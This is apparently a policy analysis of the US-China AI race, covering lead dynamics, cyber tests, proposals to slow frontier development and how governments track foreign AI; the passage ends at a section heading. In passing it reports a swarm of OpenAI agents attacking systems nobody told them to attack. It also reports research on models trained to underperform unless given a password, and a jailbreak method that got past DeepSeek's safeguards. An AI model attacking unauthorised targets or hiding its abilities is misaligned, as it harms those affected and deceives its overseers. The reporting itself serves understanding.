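Chinese developers don't appear to have chosen to follow their American rivals. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4, and was by far the largest open-weight model when it was released. A company content to wait for others would probably not have paid to train it. Chinese laboratories trail mainly because they lack compute, which has forced them to become very good at following.

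The government's position is more mixed. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan, which aims for AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. A model several months behind the frontier is good enough for most of what these adoption targets require. The State Council has also told the industry to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence".

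Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the pursuit of these other goals to both industry constraints and Beijing's policy. The two are hard to separate, because a government short of chips would sensibly emphasise adoption whatever its preferences. The best evidence would be how Chinese laboratories used a large increase in chip supply. If they used it for bigger training runs, constraint was the main cause, and if they used it mostly to serve users, the emphasis on adoption was more of a choice.

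The targets also say little about how far adoption has actually gone. Qian warns that Americans often mistake Beijing's stated ambitions for achievements.

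## Could the first country to build much more capable AI win outright?

A follower can live with a lag of several months as long as it can keep up. The main argument against following in AI is that one day it might not be able to, because the leader's models would have become good enough to build much better models themselves. A few months' head start could then turn into a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals and keep them from catching up. The argument has four premises:

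1. AI speeds up AI research.
2. A country with a small lead in AI therefore pulls further ahead.
3. A large lead in AI gives its holder military or cyber superiority.
4. Rivals cannot recover by copying, theft, sabotage or force.

Many American politicians and AI executives conclude that the United States must be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans in every intellectual field. Their conclusion depends on all four premises, some of which are weaker than others.

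### Does AI speed up AI research?

AI is already speeding up AI development at Anthropic, one of the leading companies. In autumn 2026 Anthropic let researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, review its internal data and interview its staff. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but outsiders can't check this finding, the most important one for the future, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

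The AI Futures Project published a scenario in April 2025 in which AI automated coding in 2027. In its next major update, at the end of that year, it moved automated coding into the 2030s and superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, to 2034, according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*. In November 2026, the project moved its forecasts earlier again. All the forecasters who wrote that update now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, and they put the chance of AI beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under half.

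A forecast that changes by several years twice within twelve months is a poor basis for a national strategy, although the latest change is based on a measurement. The leader can win outright only if AI also helps the leader's research more than the follower's. Chinese developers have AI assistants too, and assistants a few months behind the leader's may give them most of the benefit.

### Does a small lead grow?

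Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives the clearest way to think about this. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader's capability is F, and it grows each month by

φ(F) × √(xK)

Here K is the leader's compute, x is the share that goes to research, and φ(F) is the productivity of research done with models of capability F. Because of the square root, quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace. Compute doubles every six months, and research becomes ten times as productive as F rises from 0 to 1. A leader that puts half its compute into research takes 18 months to get from 0 to 1, including 15 months to reach the halfway point.

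The follower's capability is B, and it grows each month by

own research + δ × (F − B)

The follower's own research advances by the same rule as the leader's but starts with fewer resources. The follower also progresses through diffusion, which is everything it learns from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap between them each month. This share, δ, is 10.6 percent in Gan's main example. The follower starts six months behind, and at that point diffusion accounts for 81 percent of its progress.

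Stepping the two equations forward month by month, with both countries at full speed, gives these figures:

| Month | Leader | Follower | Gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.06 | 0.06 | 6 months |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 5.9 months |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 5.7 months |
| 18 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 4.9 months |

The follower's lag shrinks by a month, but the capability gap grows elevenfold because the leader advances so much in its last few months. If AI development does accelerate like this, the usual measure of the race, months behind the frontier, will make the follower's position look safest when it is most dangerous.

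The equations also show how long the leader could stop. When it halts, the follower's own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month and diffusion closes a fixed share of whatever is left, so the follower slows down as it gets close. If its own research speed, a, is constant and the initial gap is G, the follower catches up after

ln(1 + u) / δ months, where u = δG/a

The ratio u compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. If u is 3.9 and δ is 0.13, the follower takes 12 months to catch up, twice the original lag.

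That result partly reflects the assumptions behind it. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgments, then worked backwards to find how much diffusion would produce them. The 81 percent therefore follows from two guesses, as Gan acknowledges. It also implies a very weak follower, whose own research runs only as fast as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would allow.

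China has more than that. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much compute as China. By the square-root rule, China's own research should then run at about a third of the American pace. In Gan's tests, followers at 27 and 42 percent of the leader's pace caught a halted leader in 9.1 and 7.6 months, respectively. A six-month lead would therefore probably give a head start of eight or nine months. It may be less, since Parrack thinks a leading American company has only about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart.

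### Would better AI bring military superiority?

The best evidence that the first country to build much more capable AI could win outright comes from hacking. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that had taken five months to build. Unlike the institute's earlier tests, it had no planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

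OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two best public models in July, failed every time it tried to break into AISI's hardened cyber range. GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 runs it finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra on all 12. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which no model had done in AISI's earlier tests.

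The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. The network was also small, with no cloud services, and some of Windows' stronger protections were off. A setup error let the models reach internal systems directly, though without passwords. The institute's researchers, quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, call this position "assumed compromise". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove that a model could get past a capable security team.

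The jump may have been less sudden than it looks. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published by Britain's science department (DSIT) in December 2025, describes steadier progress, with the length of some hacking tasks AI could complete doubling about every eight months. A pass-or-fail test can make steady improvement look like a leap, because a model that gets nine tenths of the way through the attack still fails. But a real break-in also fails unless the attacker completes it. The best Chinese models were six to seven months behind at hacking in October, and about that long ago the best OpenAI model could not complete this test at all. Even a modest lag could therefore mean that one country always succeeds in breaking in while another never does.

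The lead might not last long. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*, the institute thinks open-weight models could have comparable abilities in 2027.

The economist Jason Furman, interviewed in the Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?*, thinks having the best model matters for cybersecurity and military espionage, where "the second best just may not work". He thinks it matters little to most of the economy which country builds it first, because the gains depend on how people use the technology at work. He compares AI companies to a carmaker that keeps raising its cars' top speed, from 300 miles an hour to 400 and then 500, which matters only to racing drivers.

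Armed forces are slower to benefit than hackers. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argued in June 2026 that a lead of a few months means almost nothing militarily, because forces need years to absorb AI. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the publication that most military AI programmes stall between prototype and trusted use. They need clean data, secure places to run, clear rules about who may authorise what, and connections to older systems. OpenAI's models for the Pentagon run only in the cloud, and an enemy would try to cut the connection to it early in a war.

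Suppose an army needs three years to make good use of a new model and its rival's developers are six months behind. The rival will have an equivalent model long before the army has finished adopting the first one, and whichever force adopts faster will be ahead in the field. Ding and Dafoe would expect this outcome, based on their history of electricity. This reasoning applies much less well to hacking, because an intelligence agency can run a model from a data centre without buying new weapons or retraining troops.

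People who think the first country could gain a decisive advantage answer that sufficiently capable AI would handle its own adoption. In a February 2025 interview with Jordan Schneider, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared the AI that companies are trying to build to a country of 10 million polymaths of Nobel Prize standard who could control drone swarms and analyse intelligence (Schneider, in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*). Today's purchasing delays would be a poor guide to how quickly a government with such AI could put it to use.

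Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal advantage in models becomes military domination when factories, energy, minerals, alliances and logistics also matter. China is far ahead in manufacturing. Even AI that could do the work of ten million brilliant engineers would need factories to build drones, and robots are improving more slowly than software.

To dominate China or Russia, a country would also have to neutralise their nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes how AI might help, by locating submarines and launchers or breaking into command systems, and treats this as a danger of racing. A nuclear power that merely suspected its weapons were vulnerable might keep them ready to launch immediately, so the leading country would face its greatest risk of war before it had achieved dominance.

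### Could rivals recover?

Followers could steal the leader's model weights instead of waiting for diffusion, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out. On a common five-level security scale, AI companies reach level 2 or 3, and only level 5 would reliably keep out a determined major state. Moving up would take much longer than a few months. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as China can take the weights or distil the models. Even in the original AI 2027 scenario, which helped popularise the idea of a sudden takeoff, China steals the leading American model and stays close to parity, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

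Stealing a model's weights doesn't make a country equal to the leader, however, because the number of copies it can run depends on how many chips it has. If China stole a model as good as America's, the United States could still run about nine copies for every Chinese one, and could use some of them to defend its networks.

A rival that feared permanent defeat could also attack the project with sabotage, cyberattacks or missiles aimed at data centres. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have proposed a system of deterrence based on this threat, called mutual assured AI malfunction. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it would hold for long, because developers keep finding ways to train good models with less hardware, and big data centres would eventually stop being necessary. Better security would also block hacking and sabotage first, leaving a rival government with only missiles.

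Most of the evidence on how AI normally spreads from leaders to followers dates from before AI began to speed up its own development. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues against dropping safety rules to win the race, because no lead lasts. On Arena, the voting site, the top American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. Over two years, the cost of training a model to the level of OpenAI's GPT-3 fell from $4.6 million to $450,000. Leaks, open models and researchers who change jobs also spread the technology.

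Abiri argues persuasively that a follower can cheaply reach a level the leader has already passed. Reaching the leader's current level is different. Diffusion through all these channels has kept the lag short, but Chinese models still stayed about seven months behind on average through 2025. In Gan's equations, the same steady diffusion can still end in an enormous capability gap.

It is also unclear how large a gap would be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI advancing through numbered levels. A country at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. They add that the leading country wins only if its government keeps control of its AI. The faster AI improves itself, the more likely humans are to lose control of it.

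Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express these doubts as payoffs. In the racers' view, racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, a race between both countries 2, and holding back while the other races 0. Each country then does better by racing, whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of racing alone to 3, because a decisive advantage is doubtful, and the value of a mutual race to 1, because a race is dangerous. With these values, racing is no better than holding back if the rival holds back, but it is still better if the rival races. These payoffs alone therefore don't justify restraint. Justifying it also requires the claim that a country which doesn't race makes its rival less likely to race.

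### How much could the leader slow down?

This became a practical question in September 2026, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His two reasons were AI's growing role in building its successors and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside the companies, then coordinating among democracies, and finally seeking agreements with authoritarian governments.

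Amodei also wrote that pacing among democracies is "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes", because a longer slowdown would let China pull ahead. He therefore wants to widen the lead. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he thinks tighter chip controls and better protection against theft could do this over the next three to five years.

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the proposal. President Trump rejected it, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China's state-run Global Times called it an attempt to preserve American hegemony. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. He called the delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead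 of Chinese ones.

Qian asked people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead before slowing down how large it would have to be, and none of them had a clear answer. American policy seems to assume that a bigger lead is always better. Qian thinks the obstacle is largely psychological. Because tests keep showing that China is behind, people look for hidden Chinese strengths in talent, electricity or data, and if every such strength is a reason to wait, no lead will ever be enough. The supposed advantage in data is doubtful, since Chinese makes up only about 1.1 percent of web content and developers in both countries train mostly on the same Western text.

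Qian lists faster self-improvement by American AI among the usual recommendations for widening the lead. That would defeat the purpose, because Amodei wants to slow self-improvement down.

Qian is right that the debate lacks a number, although Gan's equations may provide a way to find one. A leader that stops completely would lose its lead in perhaps eight or nine months, but one that only slows down can stay ahead much longer. In the equations, the follower never overtakes the leader as long as the leader advances at least as fast as the follower would through its own research alone. A leader with nine times the follower's compute can do that with a ninth of the compute it would use for research at full speed, or about 6 percent of its total compute. In Gan's main example, where the follower is weaker, 0.86 percent is enough.

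Parrack reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that compute is the lasting American advantage, so the United States could slow its research somewhat and still move as fast as China. ChinaTalk adds that China would slow down too, because it would have less to copy, and expects limits on American research to shrink the lead but not eliminate it. Both arguments depend on China remaining short of chips. If export controls failed during a slowdown, the United States would have to spend far more than 6 percent to stay ahead.

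The two countries could also agree to pause together. Their capability gap would then stay fixed, but compute would keep growing, so a secret programme could close the gap faster the later it began. In Gan's main example, a cheating follower needs 12 months to catch up if it starts when the pause begins, 8.6 months if it starts a year later and 5.7 months if it starts two years later. This leaves the other country less time to detect and respond to cheating that starts later.

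Gan works out when this would make an agreement unworkable. Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, cheating undetected is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1. A country caught cheating in time ends up in the race, so cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32 percent, because 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. The less time inspectors have, the more inspection it takes to reach 32 percent, but neither country will spend more on inspection than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding the race. At Gan's assumed cost of inspection, the spending required reaches that limit when catching up takes 6.9 months, almost 19 months into the pause. Halving the cost extends the 19 months to nearly 32, while doubling the growth rate of compute cuts them to about 11.

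Gan made up the payoffs and inspection costs to illustrate the method, so these dates are not predictions. The more reliable result is that an agreement to pause gets harder to keep as chips accumulate, even if neither side's best model improves.

Even a country that successfully cheats on a pause might not win outright. In Gan's example, a follower that secretly starts work at the beginning of a 36-month pause overtakes the paused leader. But the leader restarts on schedule with much more compute and still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6. Cheating helps the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower can use it to break into the leader's networks before the pause ends.

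## Who tracks foreign technology, and what do they look for?

Many governments watch foreign technology, but the United States has published more than most about how it does so. Its basic list of what to look for consists of the four types of technological surprise mentioned earlier, which come from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the armed forces' intelligence service. The table below gives the National Academies' example of each type and adds early signs that a foreign service could have looked for.

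| Type of surprise | The Academies' example | Possible early signs |
|---|---|---|
| A breakthrough in science or engineering | American stealth aircraft | Research papers, and hiring across unusual combinations of fields |
| Progress made in secret | The British machine that helped break Enigma | Purchases, building work, scientists who drop out of public view |
| Faster progress than expected | British radar in 1940 | Test results and production rates compared with forecasts |
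| A new use of existing tools | German tank divisions in 1940 | Exercises, doctrine, newly reorganised units |

Real cases don't always fit a single category. Stealth aircraft were a breakthrough, but the United States also built them in secret. Radar is a doubtful example of surprise through speed. The Academies attribute Britain's advantage to better sets, whereas Mark Brow attributes it to the country's control system. If Brow is right, Britain surprised Germany with a new use of a technology both had, and a German analyst who compared only the radar sets would have missed it.

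The Academies' committee thought that research spending guards best against breakthroughs and unexpectedly fast progress. That leaves spies and satellites to detect secret progress, and people who watch foreign armies to spot new uses of technology.

### The American system

The United States has 18 intelligence agencies. Congress gave the national intelligence programme $78.1 billion for fiscal 2026, and the military intelligence programme has another $31 billion, according to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*. The public figures don't show how much of this is spent on tracking foreign technology. The DIA and the armed services' own centres study foreign weapons. The CIA recruits spies and has had a mission centre for technology since 2021. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts communications, and two other agencies run the spy satellites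 and interpret their pictures. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates them all.

ODNI's most visible product is the Annual Threat Assessment. The March 2026 edition devoted one of its three parts to technology and singled out AI and quantum computing, as Wang (2026) reports in *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment*. According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), the agencies called AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and China the most capable competitor. That ranking is of little use to a government deciding whether to follow, which needs to know how many months separate the two countries, whether the gap is growing, and which armed forces are using the technology. The agencies may answer those questions in classified reports.

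President Biden gave the agencies more specific work in a national security memorandum on AI, signed on 24 October 2024. White House and ODNI staff had 90 days to review the country's intelligence priorities, to help agencies spot foreign threats to American AI. ODNI had 180 days to identify the points in the AI supply chain that foreigners could most plausibly disrupt. The 90 days ran out on 22 January 2025, two days after President Trump took office and revoked the executive order that had called for the memorandum. Revoking the order did not automatically cancel the memorandum. But Trump then told officials to review everything done under the order and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy, so the memorandum's tasks may no longer apply.

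Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 set tasks closer to a follower's needs. The intelligence agencies, the Energy Department and CAISI (the Commerce Department's AI testing centre) were to collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. The Pentagon and ODNI were to keep comparing how far American and rival security forces had adopted AI. CAISI was to evaluate rivals' models, including their capabilities and how widely people used them. The plan is a policy statement that a president can change at any time.

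### What is law and what is not

Only one of the recent intelligence bills has become law. It was enacted on 18 December 2025 as part of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), replacing an earlier draft, the U.S. House's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). The Senate's intelligence committee approved the U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) by 14 votes to 3 in May, and the House Intelligence Committee (2026) passed its own version on 20 July.

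| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Main provisions on foreign technology |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 act | Law | A strategy for collecting and sharing intelligence on foreign critical technologies; removal of DeepSeek's app from intelligence systems; guidance on protecting AI from theft |
| House draft for fiscal 2026 | Superseded | Net assessments of China, which are missing from the act |
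| Senate bill for fiscal 2027 | Not law | Sharing threat intelligence with AI developers; risk assessments before exports of AI technology; research on hostile AI systems |
| House bill for fiscal 2027 | Not law | More money for agencies' use of frontier models; better use of open sources; a chief AI officer for all the agencies |

The fiscal 2027 bills may not pass soon. Most federal AI legislation enacted since late 2022 has been part of the annual defence bill, as Kraus (2026) notes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. As of 17 November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass this year's defence bill, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

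Section 6623, the most relevant part of the 2026 act, gave the Director of National Intelligence 60 days to write a strategy for coordinating how the agencies collect, analyse and circulate intelligence on critical and emerging technologies. The strategy must also cover sharing intelligence with departments outside the agencies, including those responsible for research, public health and export controls, because they often have to act on it. Commerce officials, for example, can't close a gap in an export rule if they don't know that a Chinese company has found a way round it.

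Otherwise the act's provisions on AI are mostly about protecting and using American systems. Congress was more demanding about biotechnology. Six agencies must each name a senior official for it, and the Director must report the exact number of people working on biotechnology threats. The act also calls for a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal joint judgment by the agencies, of China's advances in biotechnology. The public text has no equivalent for Chinese AI, though Congress may have addressed it in the act's classified parts. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* also binds agencies to directions in two committee reports.

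Dropping the House's net assessments looks like a mistake. A net assessment compares two countries' strengths, while ordinary intelligence describes only the foreign side. Measuring how far one country lags another requires that comparison, so an agency that is forbidden or unwilling to study its own country can't do it.

The Senate bill would help with a different blind spot. AI companies often see foreign efforts to copy their models before the government does, because the evidence is in their own usage records. Section 701 would create a three-year pilot programme through which the NSA could share intelligence about such attempts with developers, and would exempt what the companies report in return from public records requests. It would cover only developers that supply the intelligence agencies or the Pentagon, however much foreign interest other companies' models attracted.

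The more ambitious Section 709 would require ODNI to send the president and Congress a written risk assessment at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licensed any export of advanced AI chips, chip-making equipment or American model weights. The Senate Intelligence Committee wrote in its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) that it knew of no formal mechanism for getting such an assessment to the president in time. The bill sets no minimum export size, so a small order of controlled chips would need the same assessment as an order for a giant data centre. The analysts writing it would probably be among the few who understand Chinese AI.

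### An old complaint

In 2013 a commission that Congress had set up to review the intelligence agencies' research programmes criticised them for making only a limited effort to discover rivals' research plans and capabilities, especially outside the military. This mattered because civilian companies can develop technologies that later become militarily important, as with AI.

The CIA's technology centre and the 2026 act were both responses, although an order to write a coordination strategy 12 years later suggests that coordination was still poor. Other changes could weaken this work. In August 2025 ODNI announced that it would close the Strategic Futures Group, which had produced the government's long-range *Global Trends* reports. The Senate bill would abolish the intelligence community's Innovation Unit and a programme for teaching critical foreign languages, though it would also create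 a fellowship that sends intelligence staff to work at technology companies. AI translation may make the loss of language training less serious, but people still have to recognise which translated papers matter.

China has studied foreign research more seriously than the United States has, and for longer. It founded the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China in 1956 to collect and analyse this research. In 2021 William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University described the national network that grew around the institute and works mainly from open sources. A country that expects to follow others has more reason to build such a network than the United States has had, since American agencies are used to their country being ahead.

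### How governments test foreign models

CAISI's first evaluation of Chinese models, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It found the American models better overall, particularly at software engineering and hacking. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

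Open weights make this kind of testing much easier. Testers can run the model on their own computers instead of sending questions to the developer's servers, as they must with a closed model, so the developer can't see the questions or quietly substitute a different version. They can also train the model further to bring out skills it doesn't readily show. If more Chinese companies follow Alibaba in keeping their best weights private, American officials will lose some of their best evidence.

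CAISI's results deserve some caution because it belongs to a department charged with promoting American technology. It estimates a longer Chinese lag than most others do, but its use of unpublished test questions may be enough to explain the difference.

Britain's AI Security Institute is the closest allied counterpart, and the two jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking ability in 2026. Other allied services have looked mainly at the risks to users. In February 2025, South Korea's National Intelligence Service warned that DeepSeek's app collected too much personal data. It also found that the app described kimchi as Korean when asked in Korean and as Chinese when asked in Chinese. That November, Taiwan's National Security Bureau reported security problems in five Chinese chatbots. These checks help a government decide whether to ban an app, but show little about how fast Chinese AI is improving.

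The Senate bill would also have the United States work with its "Five Eyes" partners (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) to improve intelligence cooperation with countries in the Indo-Pacific. Some of the most useful evidence on AI would come from places such as Singapore and Malaysia, where chips pass through and Chinese companies rent them.

### What to watch in AI

Sensors can detect some weapons when they are tested. According to the Senate committee's report, a seismic station in Kazakhstan detected a Chinese nuclear test on 22 June 2020. The committee also wants the agencies to study American companies' hypersonic test flights so that sensors can recognize foreign missiles. Training an AI model produces no signal this clear, so analysts have to combine weaker indicators, chosen in advance, and each of them can mislead.

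#### Inputs

A frontier model needs chips, electricity, money and skilled people. Analysts estimate chip supplies from customs records, manufacturers' sales and smuggling prosecutions, but the results are rough. In 2025 the think tank CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. A count of chips inside China also excludes those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

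Satellites can photograph a data centre's substations and cooling equipment, which give a fair idea of its maximum power. The images can't show whether the machines inside are training a new model, serving customers or doing nothing. In March 2025 *MIT Technology Review* cited Chinese reports that up to 80 percent of China's newly built computing capacity was unused. An analyst who counted only buildings would have badly overestimated the country's progress.

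Spending figures can also understate what a technology cost to develop. DeepSeek's technical paper on its V3 model gave a training cost of about $5.6 million, and in January 2025 many investors took this as the price of catching up with America. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. The paper had stated that the figure covered only the final training run, at an assumed rental price for the chips, and left out earlier research and experiments.

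Those who track foreign technology learn about the people working on it from author lists, job advertisements and professional networking sites. The press reported in 2025 that DeepSeek had restricted some employees' foreign travel. The restrictions may show that Beijing valued their work, but a company worried about rivals poaching its staff might also impose them.

A rival can hide its inputs by buying chips through shell companies and splitting its training among ordinary commercial data centres. Exaggerating its inputs is harder, because satellites can detect heat, so a convincing fake has to use real electricity. But a government could run pointless work at a half-empty site for a few weeks if it thought the deception was worth the cost.

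#### Research

Papers and patents are easy to collect, and AI can now read and translate them in bulk. The House Intelligence Committee wants agencies to make such open-source material a regular part of planning what to collect. But counting papers and patents is a poor way to judge which country leads. The UN's patent agency found that inventors in China filed about 38,000 families of generative AI patents between 2014 and 2023, six times as many as inventors in the United States. Yet every frontier model from 2023 through 2025 was American. Chinese local governments had long subsidised patent filings, which rewarded quantity.

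A halt in publication can be an important sign. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals no longer carried papers on nuclear fission. He correctly concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb project. In AI, companies may also stop publishing for commercial reasons. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training method, citing competition as well as safety, and other American companies also became more secretive. A Chinese analyst would have had to work out whether they were hiding weapons work or protecting their profits.

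A government that had read about Flyorov could hide a programme by letting its scientists keep publishing minor results. It could also publish accurate papers that leave out a crucial step. The best check is to test whether the published method performs as described, which requires the watching country to have capable researchers and spare compute.

#### Outputs

Released models are the strongest evidence of a foreign developer's capabilities because testers can measure them directly. But the developer chooses what to release and when, so an assessment based on releases gives only a minimum estimate of those capabilities.

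Developers can also make a model look better than it is. In April 2025, the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered on the voting site now called Arena was tuned for conversation and differed from the version people could download. A developer could make a model look worse, too. In 2024, AI safety researchers trained models to do badly at certain tasks unless the question contained a password. A little more training on good answers often recovered the hidden skill. That training usually requires the model's weights, which a tester who can only send questions to the developer's servers doesn't have.

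#### Use

Of the four groups, only military contracts and exercises can show whether a rival is fielding its AI. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a study by three Georgetown University researchers, identified 343 AI-related contracts among more than 66,000 purchasing records that Chinese military units and state defence companies published in 2020. The contracts covered uses such as drones, surveillance and predicting when equipment would need repair.

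Public notices leave out secret purchases, so they probably omit the most important contracts. A notice proves only that a unit ordered something. The equipment may never work, and a supplier may have added "intelligent" to the product's name to win the contract. Exercises are better evidence because they show soldiers using the system, but armies stage them partly for foreign observers. The Soviet Union exaggerated the size of its bomber force at an air show in 1955.

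Signs of use also arrive last. A follower that waited for them would know exactly what it had to match, but it might be too late to do so. Inputs can be seen earliest but reveal the least about the result, so an agency has to start with the vaguest evidence and refine its judgment as firmer evidence arrives.

### A worked tripwire

The National Academies compare signs of a technological advance to a smoke alarm, which gives people time to react before the fire reaches them. They also say that people in organisations typically respond to surprise by slowing down or freezing, then spend time working out what has happened. A tripwire is an observation that a government agrees in advance will trigger a particular decision, and it is meant to shorten that second stage.

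Suppose a country is content to trail a rival in AI by six months, but mainly fears that the rival will secretly start a far larger project. If that happens, the country wants to buy $1 billion of compute at once. Responding late would cost it $3 billion in lost security and emergency spending. It should therefore buy the compute whenever the probability of a secret project exceeds one third, since a third of $3 billion is $1 billion. These figures are invented to show the method.

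Analysts think the chance of such a project in any year is 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. They choose two signs:

- A new data centre runs at full power for 60 days while its owner's public cloud business doesn't grow. They would expect to see this in 60 percent of cases if there were a secret project and in 15 percent if there weren't, so seeing it multiplies the odds by 4.
- At least five of 20 leading researchers stop publishing and attending conferences. The figures are 45 and 15 percent, which multiplies the odds by 3.

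After the first sign, the odds are 4 to 9, or 31 percent, so the government only looks harder. If the second sign follows, the odds rise to 12 to 9, or 57 percent, and the government makes the purchase.

Suppose the rival needs 12 months from the start of training to put the system into use. The first sign appears after two months and the second is clear by month four, which leaves eight months to respond. Analysts spend one of those months looking for innocent explanations, and buying and installing the compute takes the other seven. If ministers also spent two months debating the cost, the response would arrive two months too late. So before the first sign appears, they need to agree on the trigger, set aside the money and name the official who can release it.

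A real agency would have to consider that an ordinary commercial launch could explain both signs, because a company preparing one might fill a data centre and keep its researchers quiet. The second sign should then count for less. If it appears in 30 percent of innocent cases that already show the first, it multiplies the odds by only 1.5 and the probability reaches 40 percent, which is still just enough to justify acting.

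A bigger problem is that the tripwire would miss most secret projects, because both signs appear in only 27 percent of them (0.60 × 0.45). Adding a third sign as informative as the second, and acting when the data centre and at least one of the other two signs appear, would raise that to 42 percent. If the signs are otherwise unrelated, it would also nearly double the chance of a false alarm in a year without a project, from about 2 percent to 4. At a cost of $1 billion for a false alarm and $3 billion for a missed project, the extra sign is worth having.

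If the rival learned what the tripwire was, it could also adapt by sending its researchers to conferences as usual, so that the second sign never appeared. The government should therefore keep the signs secret and change them from time to time, even if it announces that it has a tripwire. It also needs a rule for standing down. If the rival releases an ordinary commercial model that accounts for the full data centre, the country should be able to cancel part of its order or rent the new compute to its own companies.

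## How well can foreign technological progress be predicted?

The tripwire in the last example works only if analysts can judge roughly how likely a rival's project is and how long it will take. Four American cases show that their record on both is uneven.

| Case | What Washington expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First Soviet atomic bomb | Most probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest (July 1948) | Tested on 29 August 1949 |
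| First satellite | The Soviet Union able to launch one in 1957 (March 1957) | Launched on 4 October 1957 |
| Soviet intercontinental missiles | 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961 (February 1960) | 25 at most, and probably about four |
| Chinese reasoning model | No formal public forecast, but a common belief that China could not build competitive AI at scale | DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 |

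Agencies can fail to collect the evidence, or collect it and misread it. They can also give a sound warning that nobody acts on.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

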